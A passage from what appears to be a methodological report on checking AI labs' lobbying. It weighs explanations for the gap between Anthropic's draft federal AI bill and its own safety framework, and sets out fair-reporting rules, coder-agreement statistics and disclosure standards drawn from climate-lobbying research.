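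For comparison, he said that on California's SB 1047 he had sketched several alternative structures, written most of the company's letter on amendments and telephoned the governor. For a real federal bill, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington. SB 1047's sponsor and the governor's office could confirm the California part. If they did, it would be more plausible that he had treated the federal text as a minor task. But it wouldn't show that he would have made the text stronger if he had worked on it more, because the changes Anthropic sought in 2024 softened SB 1047.

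The company described the text differently in October. A spokesperson said that "this bill represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The statement also called these "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) records. The courts' test for changing stories gives a mixed result here. Cimino and Amodei agree that congressional interest prompted the text, but the spokesperson called it a bill and defended its contents, whereas Amodei later described it as less than a first draft. The difference could have arisen because a hurried press officer defended a document that neither they nor the chief executive had read.

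Amodei's account also doesn't explain why the people who wrote the draft, who presumably knew the framework well, introduced the problems. It only explains that he missed them because he didn't read the draft.

### Four explanations

The table shows which clauses each explanation would have led us to expect. "Unclear" means that a reasonable person could argue either way.

| Clause | Commercial interest | Fear of the executive | What could pass | Poor review |
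|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators certify themselves, and labs may pay them | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Only a court can block a model | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| The court owes evaluators no deference | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commerce can't set standards | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| States lose their laws on disclosure, evaluation and reporting | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
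| States can't suspend a model | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| State liability law survives | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Stronger duties on security and automated research | No | No | No | No |

Commercial interest predicts the most clauses. A month before the leak, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just made a profit for two quarters in a row. A government that could suspend its models would worry investors. Some of Amodei's critics on social media instead accused him of wanting strict rules to hold back open-weight competitors. The draft fits that accusation badly, because a lab trying to burden its rivals would want expensive audits by licensed firms, and the draft allows cheap ones by firms that certify themselves. If profit shaped the text, it was probably because Anthropic wanted to avoid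 regulation. But that motive doesn't explain why Anthropic kept state liability law, which exposes it to lawsuits, or added duties that FRONTIER lacks.

Anthropic has more reason to fear the executive branch than the critics' phrasing might suggest, given the June order against its models and its dispute with the Pentagon. LawAI, which doesn't sell AI models, called it a serious problem that officials were using powers not designed for frontier AI, with "no due process for the affected company". A company with that fear would want courts involved and would hesitate to let the Commerce Department write standards. It might even distrust government licensing, since officials could refuse licences to evaluators they disliked.

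But the same worry doesn't justify ignoring independent evaluators. Their findings would help a court tell a real danger from a political vendetta, so a lab that feared only the government should want the court to take them seriously. The worry doesn't justify restricting the states either, because the order in June came from the federal government.

It is also unclear how much protection the draft offered. Stanciuc reports that it would bar any agency or official other than Commerce from suspending a model, while Cimino said that it doesn't replace export controls or other national security powers. The June order was an export control, so if Cimino is right, the draft wouldn't have prevented the abuse that Anthropic had most reason to fear. That would be strange if Anthropic had chosen the wording because of that fear, unless it thought Congress would never limit those powers.

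The third explanation is that Anthropic wrote what it thought Congress would accept. This explains preemption fairly well. Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state laws, according to LawAI. A week before the leak, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that any federal framework had to be a "unifying, preemptive statute". Cimino also said that some members had deep reservations about a law that didn't limit regulation at either the state or federal level.

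Other parts of the draft went further than those politics required. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) shows that Obernolte and Trahan's June version would have overridden state laws for only three years. ArcaMax reported that, according to a summary of that version, state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. Even so, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that it would turn the floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, had also agreed to license evaluators and to let the Secretary of Commerce suspend models. Their bill may still fail, but Anthropic would need other evidence that dropping those provisions would win votes.

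The remaining explanation is poor internal review, which is the one Amodei gives. It fits the missing standards for evaluators and the thresholds copied from California. It may also fit the preemption clause's effect on Illinois. Amodei says Anthropic played a key part in passing the country's strongest AI law there, and Hashim lists an Illinois law, SB 315, among those the draft would override. Someone who had worked on that law might have objected to the clause.

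The main mistakes that critics found favour the labs, though, and if carelessness were the whole explanation, we might expect some to make the bill too strict. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because unfinished bills tend to be lenient. Leaving out a duty makes a law lighter, and few people leave out an exemption by accident. The instruction to consider the developer's losses is stronger evidence, because somebody had to think of it and write it down.

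In the draft, Anthropic asked for less on evaluators, updating and state law than its published reasoning implies, so the reasoning probably didn't determine those clauses. The provisions on security and automated research show that it did influence others. The cause of the gap is less certain, but some mixture of self-protection and weak review seems most likely. The text doesn't show whether Anthropic was protecting its revenue or protecting itself from officials it distrusted. Political calculation seems to explain little beyond preemption.

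### What would decide between them

Anthropic has promised a new version of the preemption clause, and the explanations differ about what else should change.

| Explanation | What the next version should look like |
|---|---|
| Commercial interest | A narrower preemption clause, with unlicensed evaluators and the same high bar for blocking |
| Fear of the executive | Courts still control blocking, but an independent body sets standards for evaluators and courts give weight to their findings |
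| What could pass | The text becomes stricter if the new Congress favours regulation more than the old one |
| Poor review | Every mismatch with the framework disappears, including those that drew few complaints |

The researcher should record these predictions before the new text appears. They are an imperfect test, because a company worried about its reputation would also fix whatever critics complained about. The less publicised clauses are therefore the most informative. If Anthropic drops the instruction about harm to the developer and replaces "imminent" with the framework's "significant" without outside pressure, carelessness becomes a much better explanation.

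In his essay of 30 November, Amodei outlined a law that would include testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in each lab, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. This improves on the draft bill by going further, but he published it six weeks after the backlash and described it as an early outline. It will count for more once Anthropic drafts it as legislation.

Some existing documents would be better evidence than any new text. The congressional offices could say whether they asked for sample language or a complete bill. Anthropic could publish its instructions to the drafters and the earlier versions. If an early version had standards for evaluators, the comments would show who removed them, and perhaps whether that person mentioned cost, the White House or votes. If no version had them and nobody noticed they were missing, that would support Amodei's account. Anthropic published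 its framework in the same month as the government's order, so the researcher should also check whether Anthropic had proposed going through the courts before 12 June. If it had, the idea can't have come from that order.

The most useful later evidence would be Anthropic's position on FRONTIER itself. For example, a member of Congress might propose keeping the licensed auditors and the Secretary's power to suspend a model, but requiring a court to review each suspension within a few days. A lab that mainly feared arbitrary orders should find that acceptable, while one that mainly wanted to avoid business interruptions would still object, because even a short suspension could ruin a release. Amodei has said he will lobby in person at both the state and federal levels in the coming months, so someone could ask him about the proposal directly.

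## Reporting a finding fairly

The wording of a finding should match what the researcher can prove. A researcher who has compared Anthropic's draft bill with its framework can confidently report that the draft asks for less than the framework does on evaluators and state law. Reporting that Anthropic used safety as cover for profit would take much more evidence.

### Four claims and the evidence for each

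| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The argument doesn't support the policy | The lab's premises and the exact request | A premise the lab already held that closes the gap |
| The lab's statements conflict | Two dated statements about the same fact or policy, read in context | New evidence, or a different bill, between the two dates |
| The position tracks the lab's interest better than its reasoning | Every case in which interest and reasoning predict different positions | Cases the researcher left out |
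| The lab invented the reason afterwards | Internal documents, testimony or a clear sequence of dates | An earlier record of the lab relying on that reason |

Claims further down the table are harder to prove, but proving one doesn't prove those above it. For example, a reason that a lab invented after choosing its policy can still support that policy.

The evidence is strong enough to say that the argument doesn't support some clauses of Anthropic's draft bill. Some evidence supports the claim about interest, but no public evidence shows that Anthropic invented a reason afterwards. A fair headline would be "Anthropic's draft bill requires less than its own framework".

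Dates can be misleading evidence for the last claim. If a lab asks for a licensing law in March, and in June starts citing a danger its researchers discovered in May, the discovery can't have caused the request. But the lab may already have feared something similar, so it is safer to write that the lab "first gave this reason three months after making the request".

Testimony should come from someone who took part in the decision. Former employees may have a grudge or own shares in the company, so a document or a second witness should support what they say.

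### Five common errors

| Error | How it shows | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing only damaging quotations | Every quotation looks bad, although the record is mixed | Ask someone else to pick the rows that most favour the lab, and print those too |
| Treating a trade association's view as a member's | The report names the company, but the association signed the letter | Look up who signed |
| Reading silence as opposition | There is no document behind the word "opposes" | Require a dated source for every position |
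| Treating a company as one mind | One person's remark or donation stands for the whole company | Name the person or team, and see whether the sentence still supports the conclusion |
| Counting a compromise as a first preference | The only evidence is support for the final text | Find out what the lab asked for before the bargaining began |

InfluenceMap's *A Review of CA100+ Company Disclosures on Industry Association Lobbying* (2021) examined the reviews that 24 large polluters had published of their trade associations. All 24 companies appeared to have picked out the associations' positive general statements and overlooked evidence of lobbying against climate policy. A critic can likewise pick out negative statements and overlook favorable evidence. Readers can catch such selective use of evidence more easily if the researcher publishes the whole record, with the exact extract and a saved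 copy of the source for each entry, as InfluenceMap does.

It can be hard to tell whose view a trade association represents. *How a French Oil Executive Is Working With the Trump Administration* (Jordan and Marchand, 2026) describes a TotalEnergies executive who worked with US officials to delay European methane rules while representing an association of oil and gas producers. His role links TotalEnergies to the effort more closely than ordinary membership would, but he was speaking for the association, so a researcher should ask TotalEnergies whether it wants the delay too.

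Companies often belong to associations they disagree with. *Leading Lobbying Practices to Drive 1.5°C Policy Action* (Hodgson and Rembert, 2022) reports that almost every company investors spoke to said it stayed in such groups for other benefits, such as their work on tax or trade. Sustainability chiefs gave the same explanation in Sustainable Views' *US companies remain with associations despite divergence on climate* (2024). But *Company lobbying and climate change* (Sullivan, Black and colleagues, 2022) notes the criticism that some associations let companies publicly distance themselves from positions they actually support. A company's statement that it disagrees with its association is therefore useful evidence of its position, but not proof.

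Silence about a policy is too common to mean opposition. About three-quarters of more than 8,500 listed companies shared no public information about their climate lobbying, according to Trellis' *'Profound' secrecy in corporate climate lobbying exposed in AI-powered study* (2025). LobbyMap marks a topic "not scored" when its analysts find nothing. A researcher reporting on a lab can write "no position found" and list where they searched.

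Researchers sometimes treat a company as if it had a single view because they have no better data. Kellogg School of Management's *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (2024) describes a study of 1.2 million lobbying reports. The reports don't show which side a company took, so the researchers assumed that a company probably lobbied against climate policy if its executives gave mainly to Republicans, and for it if they gave mainly to Democrats. This may work reasonably well on average across thousands of companies, but it would be a poor way to judge one. OpenAI's inferred position, for example, would depend on whether the researcher counted Greg Brockman's donation or the money employees pledged to the other side.

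A lab that supports a bill may want that bill, or may have accepted it as a compromise. It may also hope the bill will prevent a stricter one. Sullivan and colleagues say some companies have used this tactic on climate policy. Opposition is ambiguous too. Companies told Hodgson and Rembert that an association might share a goal but object to who would bear the cost of a particular rule. If so, we would expect the association to support another rule that achieves the same goal.

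### Measuring agreement between two coders

Two people should code the record independently and report how often they agreed. Suppose they each decide whether 100 requests fit a lab's reasoning.

| | Coder B: fits | Coder B: doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: fits | 70 | 10 |
| Coder A: doesn't fit | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 requests, which sounds good. But each coder says "fits" 80% of the time. Two people guessing at that rate would both say "fits" for 64% of requests (0.8 × 0.8) and both say "doesn't fit" for 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree 68% of the time by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

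Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Kappa is 0 when coders agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, so 0.375 is low. If each coder had said "fits" for half the requests and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.6.

In this example, each coder would report that 20% of the lab's requests don't fit its reasoning, but they agree on only 10 of those requests. Printing "20%" alone would hide the disagreement. It would be better to report that both coders found a mismatch in 10 requests and at least one found a mismatch in 30, and to list the 10.

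The coders should then read the cases they disagreed on. If most of these involve positions like "support if amended", the rule for conditional support is probably unclear, and they should rewrite it and try it on new requests. For scores from -2 to +2, weighted kappa treats a disagreement between +1 and +2 as less serious than one between -2 and +2. High agreement still doesn't show that the rule is good.

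### Testing critics and rivals

A 20% mismatch is hard to interpret without the figures for the lab's rivals and accusers. The researcher should write down the arguments these groups make, predict which policies those arguments favour, and score the groups' requests by the same rules used for the lab. If a small campaign group has published too little to score, the report should say so.

Critics also have interests, including those of their donors. Anyone who quotes Public First Action criticizing another lab should mention that Anthropic helps fund the group. Anyone who quotes Leading the Future on Anthropic should mention that the group's donors include investors in AI companies. The funding doesn't show that the criticism is wrong. Researchers should disclose their own funding as well.

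### Giving the lab a right of reply

The researcher should contact the lab twice. The first message should contain only the reconstructed argument and ask whether its premises are right. If the lab first saw the argument next to a list of the lab's failures to follow it, it would be tempted to add a premise that explained them away. The second message, before publication, should contain the findings and the evidence for them.

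The report should include the lab's corrections and identify which ones the researcher accepted. If the lab adds a premise at the second stage, the researcher can give the results with and without it. The lab shouldn't get a veto. Two weeks is probably long enough for a reply. If the lab doesn't reply, "did not reply by 14 March" is fairer than "refused to explain". Critics whose arguments the researcher tested should get the same chance to respond.

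InfluenceMap accepts comments on its scores at any time. It says it has more than 500 direct exchanges a year about its analysis with over 200 companies and associations.

### What labs could publish

Much of this checking would be unnecessary if labs published what they ask governments for. The best model is the Global Standard on Responsible Climate Lobbying, which the Swedish pension fund AP7, BNP Paribas Asset Management and the Church of England Pensions Board launched in March 2022. Two public consultations on it drew more than 220 responses, according to the Church of England's *New global standard on responsible climate lobbying*. Its 14 indicators, which We Mean Business Coalition's *Corporate Climate Policy Engagement Reporting Template* (2025) lists in full, could be adapted for AI labs.

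| Indicators | What the standard asks of a company | Version for an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Commit to lobbying in line with the 1.5°C warming limit, in every subsidiary and through its associations | Commit to lobbying in line with its published safety reasoning |
| 4–5 | Make the board and a senior manager responsible | Also name who approves the position on each bill |
| 6–7 | Review its lobbying every year and consult stakeholders | Include its own safety researchers in the consultation |
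| 8–10 | Set rules for handling conflicts with associations, publish a detailed review and report what it did | List every bill on which it disagrees with an association |
| 11 | Join or create coalitions that lobby for the climate goal | Optional, since this doesn't help anyone check the lab |
| 12–13 | Disclose memberships, fees and board seats | The same |
| 14 | Assess what its lobbying achieved | List which of its amendments became law |

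None of the indicators explicitly asks for a position on each bill or the full text of submissions, which are what a researcher needs most. A standard for AI labs should therefore also require:

- the lab's position on each bill it lobbies on, with the date, the version of the bill and the amendments requested
- every submission in full, including draft bills and papers sent privately
- the reason for each position, the date the lab adopted it, and what evidence would change it

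Some companies already do parts of this. We Mean Business Coalition reports that the energy company Enel links to its policy briefings and refers to specific meetings with officials. Another energy company, Iberdrola, gives an association that lobbies against its climate position 12 months to produce a credible plan to change. If the association doesn't produce one, Iberdrola may publicly disagree, ask the association to stay out of the issue, or suspend or end its membership. The mining company BHP left three associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce.

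A lab could reasonably withhold details that would help someone build a weapon, or wait until after a vote to publish its negotiating offers, but it should still say that it withheld something. If Anthropic had published its draft bill when it first showed the bill to congressional offices, and had said whether it was a serious proposal, outsiders wouldn't have had to rely on Amodei's explanation in December.

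### Whether reviews changed corporate lobbying

The early evidence was discouraging. BHP published the first review of its industry associations at the end of 2017, and by April 2021 only 24 of the 167 companies that Climate Action 100+ was pressing had published one. Nine had left or suspended their membership of at least one association. But InfluenceMap (2021) concluded that weak reviews by BHP and Rio Tinto, another mining company, had hidden how little their associations' lobbying had improved.

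Reviews have since become more common. By 2025, 39% of the companies had published one, including 69% of those in Europe, according to Climate Action 100+'s *Net Zero Company Benchmark 2025 Results* (2025). The table combines the benchmark's figures with those in InfluenceMap's *Climate Action 100+ Target Companies and Climate Policy Engagement* (2025).

| Share of companies | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
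|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying misaligned with the Paris goals | 29% | 23% | 23% |
| Lobbying broadly aligned with them | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Published an accurate account of their lobbying | 1% | 1% | 1% |

InfluenceMap credits investor pressure for the improvement in 2024 and says most of that improvement came through trade associations. Companies may have reformed their associations or left them. These figures can't show that the reviews caused the change, because they don't separate the companies that published reviews from those that didn't.

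Part of the improvement could also come from the scoring, since LobbyMap gives an association less weight if the company publicly disagrees with it. The invented lab's Relationship Score was 36 because it sat on the board of a low-scoring association. If the lab published a review criticizing that association, and analysts cut the strength of the link from 8 to 5, its score would rise to 42.5 without anyone lobbying differently. A better measure would be whether the associations changed what they asked for.

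Voluntary disclosure can also get worse. InfluenceMap's Ciara Ellis said in Climate Action 100+ (2025) that the quality of North American companies' lobbying disclosures had fallen by over 20% that year. AI labs might similarly publish less when the politics of regulation changes, which is an argument for requiring disclosure by law.

### Staged consistency

A lab that expects researchers to compare its public positions with its submissions can make sure the two match. It could write a safety argument to fit a request it had already decided to make, or make awkward requests by phone or through a trade association. HKU Business School's *Corporate Climate Lobbying* describes "camouflaged lobbying" and lobbying through associations by companies that publicly support climate action. It appears to summarise the same study as Kellogg's brief, so its conclusion may depend on the assumption about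 executives' donations. Even so, the same tactics would work for an AI lab.

This is a good reason to treat published consistency as weak evidence of motive and to give more weight to documents written before the lab knew that anyone would check. It is a weaker argument against disclosure, because a lab that publicly supports strict audits and has to publish its submissions can't easily ask a committee in writing to drop the audits. Even if the lab only wants to look consistent, the committee still gets a letter asking for them.

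Labs would also find it harder to leave documents out of their own lists if legislators and agencies published what they received. If officials published 40 documents from a lab and the lab listed only 31 of them, a researcher could identify the missing nine and read those first.
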